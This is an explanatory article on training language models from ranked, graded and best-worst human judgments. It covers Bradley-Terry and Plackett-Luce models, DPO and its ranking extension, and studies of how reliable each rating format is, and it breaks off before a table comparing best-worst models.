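# Training language models on ranked and graded human judgments without discarding information

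## What raters say and what training usually keeps

Developers train a language model in stages. The model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, and after that stage alone it may follow a question with more stray text instead of an answer. Later stages make it useful, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works from comparisons. The model produces several responses to a prompt, paid raters judge them, and training shifts the model toward what the raters preferred. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says a core reason such data works so well is that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

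Raters often do more than pick the better of two responses. They may rank four responses, score each out of ten, or note that one is much better than another. The usual training methods, however, use pairs of responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and a common recipe keeps only the top and bottom responses for each prompt. Whether the discarded information is worth keeping depends on how reliable it is and whether a training method can use it.

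### The forms a judgment can take

A score is a number that a rater gives to one response on a fixed scale. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected twenty-five scores from 1 to 5 for each of fifteen responses to fifty open-ended prompts, 18,750 scores in all. A full ranking puts all the responses to a prompt in order without scoring them. In best-worst scaling, the rater names only the best and worst responses in a small set and leaves the others unordered.

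With a single choice, the rater names only a favourite. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, in which people pick one preferred response out of four. Image generators collect the same kind of data whenever they show a user several pictures and record which one the user chooses.

In the remaining form, raters compare two responses and grade how much better one is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and a separate option for when neither response is valid. Some other comparison scales include a middle grade for "about the same". These grades describe the difference between two responses, whereas a score such as 3 out of 5 describes one response by itself.

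### Utility, reward models and DPO

Training on judgments requires some account of how people make them. Choice models, which come from psychology and economics, explain how often people prefer an item by assigning it an unobserved number, its utility. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) uses a version in which each response has an average utility plus a random disturbance that varies between judgments, and the rater prefers the response with the higher total. The response with the higher average utility is therefore preferred more often, but not every time.

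The Bradley-Terry model gives this idea a simple form for two items. If A and B have utilities $u_A$ and $u_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}} = \sigma(u_A-u_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal utilities give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. The log-odds of preferring A equal the difference in utilities. Adding the same constant to both utilities doesn't change the probability, so we cannot tell from comparisons among the responses to one prompt whether all of them were good or all of them poor.

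A reward model learns to predict these judgments by giving each response a score. Developers usually make one from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. They treat this number as the utility and train the model to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response that the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. This is a pairwise loss, a training objective computed from two responses at a time. In RLHF, the trained reward model then scores new responses in place of the raters, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

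Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal, high reward minus a penalty of strength β for drift. The model that best meets this goal has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that formula for the reward gives

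$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. It would be very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another. What remains is a loss that involves only the language model's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

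The symbols mean the following.

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response (w for "win") and $y_l$ the rejected one (l for "lose").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x; θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage.
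- $h(y)$, the logarithm of their ratio, measures how much more likely the response has become since then. It is zero for no change and negative for a fall.
- β is a positive constant, fixed in advance, that sets how closely training holds the model to the reference.
- σ is the logistic function from above, and the minus sign with the logarithm makes the loss small when the model gives a high probability to the order that the rater chose.

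At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred response 2.7 times as likely as before and the rejected one 2.7 times less likely. The loss on that pair falls to about 0.31 if β is 0.5, the value that Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) used for a family of Japanese models in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*. It falls only to about 0.60 if β is 0.1, the setting in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), so the model has to move further from the reference to account for the same preference. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is largest for pairs that the model still has in the wrong order.

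The formula compares two responses and has no term for a third response, a score, or a judgment such as "much better". This limit comes from choosing the Bradley-Terry model, but Rafailov and colleagues point out that a similar derivation works for the Plackett-Luce model, which covers whole rankings.

### Four responses, three training records

Suppose one rater scores four responses to a prompt, A, B, C and D, at 8, 7, 6 and 5 out of 10. The ranking is A, B, C, D. A developer who wants pairs can keep all six, only the best-worst pair (A, D), or that pair with its score gap. The last column of the table gives a different set of scores that would have produced the same record.

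| What the developer keeps | Record for this prompt | Other scores for A, B, C, D with the same record |
|---|---|---|
| All six pairs | A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D | 10, 4, 3, 1 |
| Best-worst pair | A over D | 10, 3, 4, 1 |
| Best-worst pair with its gap | A over D, by 3 | 4, 2, 3, 1 |

The six pairs preserve the full order. The best-worst pair, (A, D), leaves out the middle responses, so the text of B and C never enters the training loss. A rater who names A as best and D as worst has also judged that B and C lie between them, but the pair doesn't include that information.

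The first two records omit the size of the gaps between scores. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra, 2026) gives an example with three items scored 0, 5 and 4. The item scored 5 beats each of the others, and the two wins look the same although one is by five points and the other by one. A full ranking also hides this difference. Keeping the gap for (A, D) restores one distance out of several but still omits the level of the scores, since 8 against 5 and 4 against 1 both give 3.

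Ties are a third kind of information that is lost. If the rater had given both B and C a 7, an ordinary pairwise dataset could not record the tie, because it allows only "B over C" or "C over B". Dropping the pair loses the fact that the two were close. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two models, show that ties carry information about how close the models are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% among pairs of models with nearly even records, and lower rates where one model was clearly stronger.

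A rater's uncertainty can disappear before anyone builds a pair, because a single score sheet does not record it. The scores 7 and 6 could come from someone quite sure that B is better or from someone who was almost guessing. Uncertainty can also disappear when several people judge the same thing. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, averaged them and rounded. Under that rule, raters who answer 1, 2 and 3 produce the same label as raters who all answer 2.

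### Some of the detail is noise

A developer may still have reason to discard some of this information. If, for illustration, one point of score were worth one unit of utility, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that the rater prefers A to D about 95% of the time but B to C only about 73% of the time. Roughly a quarter of the comparisons between B and C would then be recorded in reverse. Keeping only the best-worst pair discards the comparisons most likely to be wrong, along with the rest.

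Some direct evidence suggests that weak preferences are less stable than strong ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". A choice model would predict a difference in this direction, but the samples are small enough that chance could explain it. Based on this result, the researchers built their reward model from only the 291 clear preferences among the 673 judgments that favoured one side.

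Score gaps can be unreliable because people use scales differently, and one rater's 8 may be another's 6. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts rated paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared the same paintings in pairs. The comparisons were more consistent on all four of the study's measures, but only the ratings provided a common scale across categories of painting.

### Human rankings and rankings from a model

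Training usually reduces judgments to pairs, but how it does so depends on who did the judging. When people rate how strongly they prefer one response to another, teams mostly keep which response they preferred and drop the strength. Lambert calls this the most common practice, and cites early work at Anthropic in which raters used an eight-step scale that was reduced to a binary signal for training. Some developers have used the strength, as Meta did for Llama 2, but no standard method has emerged. Human rankings and choices more often become several pairs. OpenAI turned the rankings behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, into every possible pair. In a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expanded 3,144 of the four-way Community Alignment choices into 9,432 comparisons, three for each choice.

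The best-worst pair is used mainly when a model does the scoring. Tang and Feng write that in many academic studies, a reward model scores several responses and only the highest and lowest go into training. Recent reports do the same with a general language model as judge. For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt, had a judge model score most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and paired the top with the bottom if the top score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2. If A, B, C and D scored 8, 7, 6 and 5, their rule would keep A against D and discard B and C, unless A or D was more than one and a half times as long as the other. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) also paired high against low among four candidates, but required the chosen answer to be longer. Its 60,850 prompts yielded 12,204 pairs for the smaller of two models, about one for every five prompts.

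Developers have turned to model judges largely because of cost. Human preference data can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and the developers of CantoneseLLM v2 collected no human labels because they lacked the resources. Many projects use both human and model labels. *Index SLM Technical Report* describes using an in-house reward model's scores to create pairs for writing tasks, while people built and annotated the instruction-following pairs by hand. In the datasets that *DCRM* (2025) surveys, the label typically comes from a reward model or a language model acting as judge, and sometimes from a rule that the stronger model's response always wins.

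A best-worst pair leaves out the order of the middle responses, B and C, and looks the same in a data file whether a person or a reward model ranked them. A reward model can score B and C again at any time, so their order is still available. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) builds DPO pairs from only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, but it also uses the same model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. A human judgment of B against C does not reach the trained model if it is left out of the pair.

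When training on the whole list beats training on the best-worst pair, the result therefore means different things in the two cases. If a reward model produced the rankings, the result shows that the list passes on the reward model's scores more fully, including their errors. It doesn't show whether the middle of a human ranking is reliable. A reward model's errors can be large. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested existing reward models on 291 clear preferences between answers that drew on personal details about the participants. The reward models picked the response the person preferred 58.8% of the time on average, and a language model acting as judge did so 59.6% of the time.

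## Choosing what to ask: scores, rankings, or best and worst

The information a developer can keep depends on the question raters answer. Researchers in psychology, marketing and computational linguistics have compared the formats, mainly by checking whether people give the same answers again. Best-worst scaling usually does better than scores, and in one recent test it also did better than full rankings. But most of these tests used words, short phrases or faces, and showed each item more often in the best-worst condition than in the other. Repeating long language model responses that way would be expensive, so it matters how much of the advantage comes from repetition.

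### How best-worst scaling works

Jordan Louviere introduced best-worst scaling in 1991. Its main attraction is that raters don't have to judge a long list at once. The researcher arranges the items in small, overlapping sets, usually of four or five, and the rater names the best and worst in each. In a balanced design, every item appears equally often, and so does every pair of items. In *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, Burton and colleagues (2019) arranged 31 faces in 31 sets of six, so that each face appeared six times and each pair of faces appeared together exactly once.

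A simple count then turns the answers into scores:

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{\text{times } i \text{ was best}-\text{times } i \text{ was worst}}{\text{times } i \text{ appeared}}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. If a rater sees an item in six sets and picks it as best in three and worst in one, it scores (3 − 1)/6, or about 0.33. A score of zero can mean that the rater never picked the item, or picked it as best and worst equally often.

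Choosing the best and worst of K items also determines the order of 2K − 3 pairs. The best item beats the other K − 1 items, and the worst loses to the other K − 1. Both counts include the pair made of the best and the worst, so the total is 2(K − 1) − 1 = 2K − 3.

| Items in the set (K) | All pairs | Pairs settled by one answer | Pairs left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
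| 6 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 45 | 17 | 28 |

When a rater picks the best and worst of four responses, the choice settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. A developer who trains on the best-worst pair alone uses one of those five. Count scores, which subtract the times a response was picked as worst from the times it was picked as best, add nothing if one rater sees the four responses once, because the scores are always 1, 0, 0 and −1. They become informative when the same responses appear in several sets or several people judge them.

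### Two ways to measure reliability

Researchers measure test-retest reliability by having the same people do the task twice and correlating the two sets of results. They measure split-half reliability by randomly dividing the judgments into two halves, computing scores from each half and correlating those scores. Split-half reliability rises with the number of judgments, so it can be high even when individual answers are erratic.

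Two recent studies of model responses suggest that pooled preferences can be much more reliable than single judgments. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare ways of placing advertising in a response, and their pooled preferences had a split-half reliability of about 0.97. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated a single comparison preferred the same response only 68% of the time. A training pair usually rests on one judgment or a handful, so the figure for single judgments is a better indication of how noisy the pair is.

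### Words and phrases: best-worst against scores

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared the two formats using the same number of answers for each, about 64,000. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were, about half of them single words and half short phrases. In the rating condition, twenty people scored each term from −4 to 4. In the best-worst condition, ten people picked the most positive and the most negative term in each of 6,414 sets of four.

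Over 100 random splits, the average split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much wider for phrases that are harder to judge. For phrases with a negation, reliability was 0.91 for best-worst scaling and 0.78 for ratings. For the 83 of those phrases that were positive, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 and 0.17. Raters apparently cannot agree on where such a phrase belongs on a scale, though they can still place it among three others.

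People also changed their own ratings. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad presented 180 terms a second time, a few minutes to a few days later, 37% of the ratings were different. Those ratings changed by an average of 1.27 points, so most changes were small.

Best-worst scaling requires more reading per answer, however. Each answer covers four terms, so with equal numbers of answers, raters saw every term 80 times in the best-worst condition and 20 times in the rating condition. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that best-worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.95 with only 30% of the answers that ratings needed, but raters still had to read each term twelve times, compared with ten for ratings. This hardly matters for a two-word phrase, but reading is most of the work when the items are long responses.

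### Life values: best-worst against full rankings

In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) compared best-worst scaling with ranking. Participants judged the personal importance of ten life values, such as benevolence, security and power. In the first experiment, 101 people ranked all ten values twice in one session. In the second, 100 people completed a series of eleven best-worst sets twice, with five or six values in each set. In the third, 148 people did each task once.

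The researchers measured agreement between the two rounds with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exact reversal. Tau averaged 0.47 for ranking and 0.69 for best-worst scaling. Some participants saw different wording the second time, for example "helpful, honest, forgiving" in place of "benevolence". When the wording stayed the same, the averages were 0.55 and 0.82. A tau of 0.55 between two rankings means about 78% of the pairs kept their order.

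Values in the middle of the ranking changed places the most. The value in sixth place changed in 81% of cases, against 54% for first place and 62% for tenth. Best-worst scores from the third experiment may explain why. Where the wording matched, the first and last values were each about 0.4 from their neighbours, while the other neighbouring ranks were only 0.11 apart on average. Best-worst scoring also allows ties, and a typical participant's ten values had about seven distinct scores. People who rank must put near-equal values in some order, and that order can easily flip the next time.

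### How much of the advantage is repetition?

The best-worst participants in Liang and colleagues' study answered eleven questions per round, while the rankers did a single task. Each value appeared in six sets and each pair of values appeared together in three, so a best-worst score averages over six occasions. The best-worst participants also took longer, 8.6 minutes on average against 4.6. An average of several noisy answers is steadier than one answer in any format, so asking for best and worst cannot account for all of the difference between 0.55 and 0.82. A fairer test, which Liang and colleagues did not run, would have people rank the ten values several times or rank each of the eleven small sets in full.

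Burton and colleagues had 332 people judge how distinctive 30 faces looked, in two sessions several days apart. Half rated each face from 1 to 9, and the other half used best-worst scaling, picking the most and least distinctive face in each of 30 sets of five. The correlation between a person's two sessions averaged 0.53 for ratings and 0.66 for best-worst scaling. In another study, where 202 people judged the trustworthiness of 31 other faces, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.76. In both studies, each face received one rating per session but appeared in five or six best-worst sets.

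A standard result in test theory, the Spearman-Brown formula, predicts what repeating the ratings would do. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

provided that their errors are independent. For two ratings per face, this gives 0.69 in the first study and 0.77 in the second, slightly above the best-worst results. The real gain would be smaller, because people remember the score they gave a few minutes earlier. Even so, a few rounds of rating might have closed most of the gap.

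Comparison seems to have some benefit of its own. The painting study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, used each expert's ratings to infer which painting that expert would choose in each of the compared pairs. Agreement between experts, corrected for chance, was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the inferred ones. Repetition cannot explain this difference, since each figure is based on single judgments. But the comparisons took about 108 hours and the ratings about 7, so the experts could have rated everything fifteen times in the time they spent comparing.

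The advantage of best-worst scaling also shrinks when researchers pool many raters. For distinctiveness, Burton and colleagues estimated that with eight people, best-worst scores had a reliability of 0.70 and average ratings 0.66. With fifty people, the figures were 0.95 and 0.93. *Beyond Likert ratings* (Burton, Burton and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment with children and adults. Individual adults were more consistent with best-worst scaling, but their pooled scores were more reliable when they used ratings (0.98 against 0.95).

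### Best and worst are different judgments

The count score treats "best" and "worst" as equal and opposite evidence, as do widely used statistical models, which derive both answers from the same process. Dyachenko and colleagues tested this assumption on a national survey about hair care and rejected it (*Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks*, 2014). People tended to choose the worst item first and then the best, and they were surer about what they liked least than about what they liked most.

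It is risky to assume that raters of model responses behave the same way, which would make the rejected half of a best-worst pair more trustworthy than the chosen half. In Liang and colleagues' rankings, the bottom place changed more often than the top, which suggests the opposite. The difference may well depend on the material. One serious error can make the worst answer obvious, and a set of poor answers may contain one that is clearly better than the rest.

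### Tests on text that models wrote

*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) is the study that most closely matches a rater's usual job. Raters read a news article and four machine-written summaries of it. Some scored each summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5, while others used best-worst scaling, picking the most and least faithful of the four. Both groups judged each set once, so best-worst scaling had no advantage from repetition.

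The result depended on how similar the summaries were in quality. In the first collection of articles, most summaries were accurate and most scores were 4 or 5. Agreement between raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was poor in both formats but higher for best-worst scaling (0.16) than for ratings (0.04). The split-half reliability of the four summarising systems' average scores was also higher for best-worst scaling, at 0.88 against 0.46. In the second collection, the systems differed more in quality and the two formats performed about equally. Agreement was 0.25 for best-worst scaling and 0.22 for ratings, and split-half reliability was 0.90 and 0.93. The split-half figures are rough because they compare only four systems. A ten-point scale improved the ratings, and in the second collection its agreement (0.30) was higher than that of plain best-worst scaling.

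This is fairly encouraging for comparing responses that one model gives to the same prompt, which are often close in quality. A rater who would score them all 4 or 5 has to look for a difference when asked to pick the best and the worst. But the low agreement shows that raters often don't find the same difference.

*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) found less benefit from ranking. Separate groups of forty crowdworkers judged chatbot replies to 50 conversations. One group ranked all the replies, although the paper calls this best-worst scaling. These raters were no more consistent with each other than those who used a six-point scale. Both groups reached 0.75 on readability, and on coherence the ranking group reached 0.80 and the six-point group 0.83. Ranking did better on a stricter measure that also penalises raters for using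 different parts of the scale. The most consistent group scored each reply against a human-written one with a fixed value of 100, and reached 0.95 on readability and 0.92 on coherence. They took about ten minutes longer than the ranking and six-point groups, but their result suggests that a shared reference point can fix much of what is wrong with scores.

Scores and direct comparisons can also favour different responses. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for 500 pairs of responses from an early chatbot model, Alpaca-7B. The preference implied by the scores disagreed with the direct choice in 59% of pairs. The two formats picked opposite winners in only 14% of pairs; in the other 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner.

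*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* describes the judgments in the two formats as coming from the same annotators, but Bansal and colleagues used separate groups of thirteen workers. Some of the disagreement between formats therefore comes from differences between people. Within the direct comparisons, a fourth rater agreed with the pooled judgment of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. The same scoring rule gives about 63% agreement between the two formats, so changing the format produced roughly as much disagreement as changing the rater. The format probably still had some effect, because the comparison between formats uses two pooled judgments, which should agree more often than a pooled judgment and a single one.

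Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on either comparisons or scores from GPT-3.5 and used them to pick the best of 64 responses. Human evaluators who compared responses directly preferred the pick to a reference model's answer 45.1% of the time when the reward model had learned from comparisons, and 39.2% when it had learned from scores. When the evaluators gave scores instead, the model trained on scores did slightly better. An experiment that trains and tests with the same format can therefore exaggerate that format's value.

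A similar pattern appears when a language model does the judging. Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024), in *You are an expert annotator*, asked GPT-3.5 to judge the intensity of emotion in tweets. Its best-worst scores correlated with human scores at 0.78 and its paired comparisons at 0.77. Its ratings reached at most 0.66, even when it saw four tweets at a time. The test favours best-worst scaling, because the human scores came from best-worst answers on the same sets of four. Each tweet also appeared in about eight sets, but repetition is much less of an obstacle with a model judge, and all the experiments together cost about 125 euros.

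### Choosing a format for long responses

Human raters label about 260 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). At that speed, a rater needs nearly 8 minutes for four 500-token responses. Showing the same responses as six separate pairs takes 23 minutes if the rater rereads everything. Ten such responses take about 19 minutes to read once. In Liang and colleagues' design, where each item appears six times, they take almost two hours.

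Once someone has read the responses, answering further questions takes little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took an average of 419 seconds to say which of two long responses they preferred, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked in both.

A full ranking with ties allowed suits a single list of four long responses. It requires only one more judgment than a best-worst question, the order of the middle two, and the rater has already read both. Without ties, the rater must invent an order for responses that seem equal. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that even qualified people often prefer A to B and B to C but then C to A, which a ranking cannot record. To find out how common this is, a developer has to show raters some of the pairs separately.

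Best-worst questions become more useful as the list grows, because few people can rank ten or twenty responses carefully, and Liang and colleagues found that rankings were least stable in the middle. If the responses are short, it is practical to ask about overlapping sets of four or five, which makes the count scores informative. If they are long, one best-worst question about the whole list is quick but leaves most pairs unordered (28 of 45 for a list of ten).

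Scores are the format to use when the level of quality matters, because rankings and best-worst judgments only place an item relative to the others in its group. Scores also work reasonably well when the responses differ clearly, or when many people rate each one and their individual habits average out. They are weakest when one person scores several similar responses, which is common in preference data.

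The number of raters may matter more than the format. Asking the same person again reduces the noise in their answers but keeps any unusual taste, and only a second person can reveal disagreement between people. Three people who each read four 500-token responses once and rank them need about 23 minutes combined, as long as one person needs to judge the six pairs separately.

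## Writing down how likely a ranking or a best-worst answer is

Training on a rater's answer requires a formula for the probability of that answer, given the utilities of the responses. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so training adjusts the utilities to make the answers raters gave more likely. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the formula for pairs. For whole rankings, the usual choice is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. Best-worst answers have several competing models because a rater can choose the best and worst responses in more than one way.

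### From one choice to a whole ranking

The Plackett-Luce model rests on an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one item over another stay the same whatever else is available (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, *Modelling rankings in R*, 2018). If raters pick A twice as often as B when they see only those two, they also pick A twice as often as B from a list of ten.

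This is enough to fix a formula for a single choice. Take one response as a reference, say D, and define the weight of every other response as the odds of choosing it over D. D itself has weight 1. The odds hold in any list, and the chances within a list must sum to one, so the chance that a rater picks response i from a set S is

$$P(i \mid S)=\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\in S} w_j},\qquad w_i=e^{u_i}.$$

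Luce added a second assumption to get from choices to rankings. The rater picks the best response on the list, sets it aside, picks the best of those left, and repeats until one remains. Each choice uses the same weights and is independent of the earlier ones (a later section takes up the possibility that raters become less careful further down). Ragain and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to Rank*, call this repeated selection. For a ranking $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_K$ from best to worst, it gives

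$$P(y_1,\dots,y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{w_{y_k}}{w_{y_k}+w_{y_{k+1}}+\dots+w_{y_K}}.$$

Suppose A, B, C and D have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. The ranking A, B, C, D then takes three choices.

| Responses left | Rater picks | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A | 8/15 |
| B, C, D | B | 4/7 |
| C, D | C | 2/3 |

The product is 64/315, or about 0.20. This is the most likely of the 24 possible rankings of four responses, each of which would have a chance of about 0.04 if the weights were equal. The reverse ranking, D, C, B, A, has a chance of 1/315. The formula also needs little computation for longer lists. Ten responses have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, but the chance of any one of them is the product of just nine fractions.

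Luce proved that, under these assumptions, A ranks above B exactly as often as a rater would pick A from the two alone. Here that is 8/12, or two thirds of the time, whatever else is on the list. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) points out that it therefore makes no difference whether someone ranked four responses, or ranked ten and an analyst later deleted six, as long as the analyst chose the deletions without looking at the ranking. A developer who keeps the best-worst pair chooses it by looking at the ranking, so the formula for an ordinary comparison doesn't strictly apply to that pair.

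### The same model as noisy sorting

The Plackett-Luce model has a second description that involves no sequence of choices. Each response gets a score equal to its utility plus a random disturbance, and the rater sorts the responses by score. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, for which

$$P(\varepsilon\le z)=\exp(-e^{-z}),$$

the sorted list has exactly the Plackett-Luce chances. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* credits this result to John Yellott, who published it in 1977. The Gumbel distribution is lopsided, with a long tail on the high side, so a response now and then scores far above its usual level but rarely far below it. The difference between two independent Gumbel disturbances follows the logistic distribution, which is where the function σ in the Bradley-Terry model comes from.

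With Gumbel noise, sorting and repeated choice lead to the same model of rankings, so no number of rankings could show whether a rater sorted the whole list at once or worked down it one choice at a time. Ragain and Ugander note that with other kinds of noise, the two lead to different models.

### Rankings of only the top few

A rater who ranks only the best k of K responses has made the first k choices and stopped. The chance of that answer is the product of the first k fractions, and the unranked responses still count in every denominator. With the weights above, the chance of ranking A and then B is 8/15 × 4/7, about 0.30. This equals the combined chance of the two full rankings that put A first and B second. When k is 1, only the first fraction remains, which is the right formula for single choices like those in the Community Alignment dataset.

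A data file that contains just "A, then B" is ambiguous, because the rater may have seen only those two responses or ranked them at the top of a longer list. If the rater saw only A and B, the chance of that order is 8/12, or 0.67, more than twice the chance that A and B come first and second in a list of four. Turner and colleagues found that most software for fitting the model accepts one kind of partial ranking or the other. Their own package handles complete rankings of a subset but not top-k rankings. A developer therefore has to record which responses each rater saw, as well as the ones they ranked.

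### The Plackett-Luce version of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues also put DPO's expression for the reward, $r(x,y)=\beta h(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$, into the Plackett-Luce formula. As before, h(y) measures how much more likely a response has become in training. The weight of a response becomes

$$e^{r(x,y)}=Z(x)^{\beta}\,e^{\beta h(y)}.$$

The factor $Z(x)^{\beta}$ is the same for every response to the prompt. It multiplies the numerator of each fraction and every term of the denominator, so it cancels at each of the K − 1 choices, just as it does for a pair. The loss for a dataset of rankings is

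$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{\beta h(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\beta h(y_j)}}\right].$$

When K = 2, the likelihood is a single fraction, $e^{\beta h(y_1)}/(e^{\beta h(y_1)}+e^{\beta h(y_2)})$. Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives $\sigma(\beta[h(y_1)-h(y_2)])$, the preference probability in ordinary DPO. If only the top k responses are ranked, the sum over ranks stops after k terms.

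At the start of training every h is zero, all rankings look equally likely, and the loss on a list of four is log 24, about 3.18. Even the first step uses the middle of the list. At each choice, training raises h for the response the rater picked and lowers h for every response then on the list, in proportion to its current chance of selection. Ordinary DPO on the pair (A, D) first pushes A up by 0.5 and D down by 0.5, and does not move B or C. On the same scale, the Plackett-Luce loss pushes A up by 0.75 and B up by 0.42, and pushes C down by 0.08 and D down by 1.08. D gets the strongest push because the rater passed over it at all three choices.

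For the model to reproduce weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the ratio of each response's probability to the next one's has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/\beta}$. The factor is 4 when β is 0.5 and 1,024 when β is 0.1. These factors apply to the probability of a whole response, so even 1,024 amounts to a relative gain of only about 1.4% per token when spread over 500 tokens.

### Models of best-worst answers

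The best-known formula for best-worst answers is the MaxDiff model, short for "maximum difference". Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008), in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*, give it in the form that Marley and Louviere had set out in 2005. The chance of naming i as best and j as worst is

$$P(i\text{ best},\,j\text{ worst})=\frac{e^{u_i-u_j}}{\sum_{r\neq s}e^{u_r-u_s}},$$

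where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. In terms of weights, the numerator is $w_i/w_j$. With weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, the ratio for A over D is 8 and the twelve ratios add up to 24.125, so raters name A as best and D as worst about 33% of the time.

The formula holds if the rater provisionally picks a best response with probability proportional to its weight, separately picks a worst one with probability proportional to the inverse of its weight, and starts again if both picks are the same response. This is simpler than the procedure the name suggests, in which the rater considers every ordered pair and reports the one with the widest gap. That procedure gives the same formula, but few people can follow it, since a list of ten responses has 90 ordered pairs.

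Marley and colleagues also worked out which patterns the model requires in the data. One is that the chance of naming A best and D worst, multiplied by the chance of the reverse, equals the same product for any other pair on the list. This is hard to check in practice because the reverse answer is rare when the two responses differ much. They also describe a more flexible version, which raises the ratios for each list to a power specific to that list. A power below 1 brings the chances closer together, so it could represent a list whose responses raters found harder to compare.

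In a sequential model, the rater settles one end of the list before the other. If the best comes first, the rater picks it in proportion to the weights and then picks the worst of the rest in proportion to their inverse weights:

$$P(i\text{ best},\,j\text{ worst})=\frac{w_i}{\sum_{r}w_r}\times\frac{1/w_j}{\sum_{s\neq i}1/w_s}.$$

According to de Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, most software packages use this product and call it MaxDiff. A rater may also choose the worst item first, as people tended to do in the hair care survey that Dyachenko and colleagues analysed. Or the rater may form a complete Plackett-Luce ranking and report only the best and worst items.

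The table compares these models for the same four weights.

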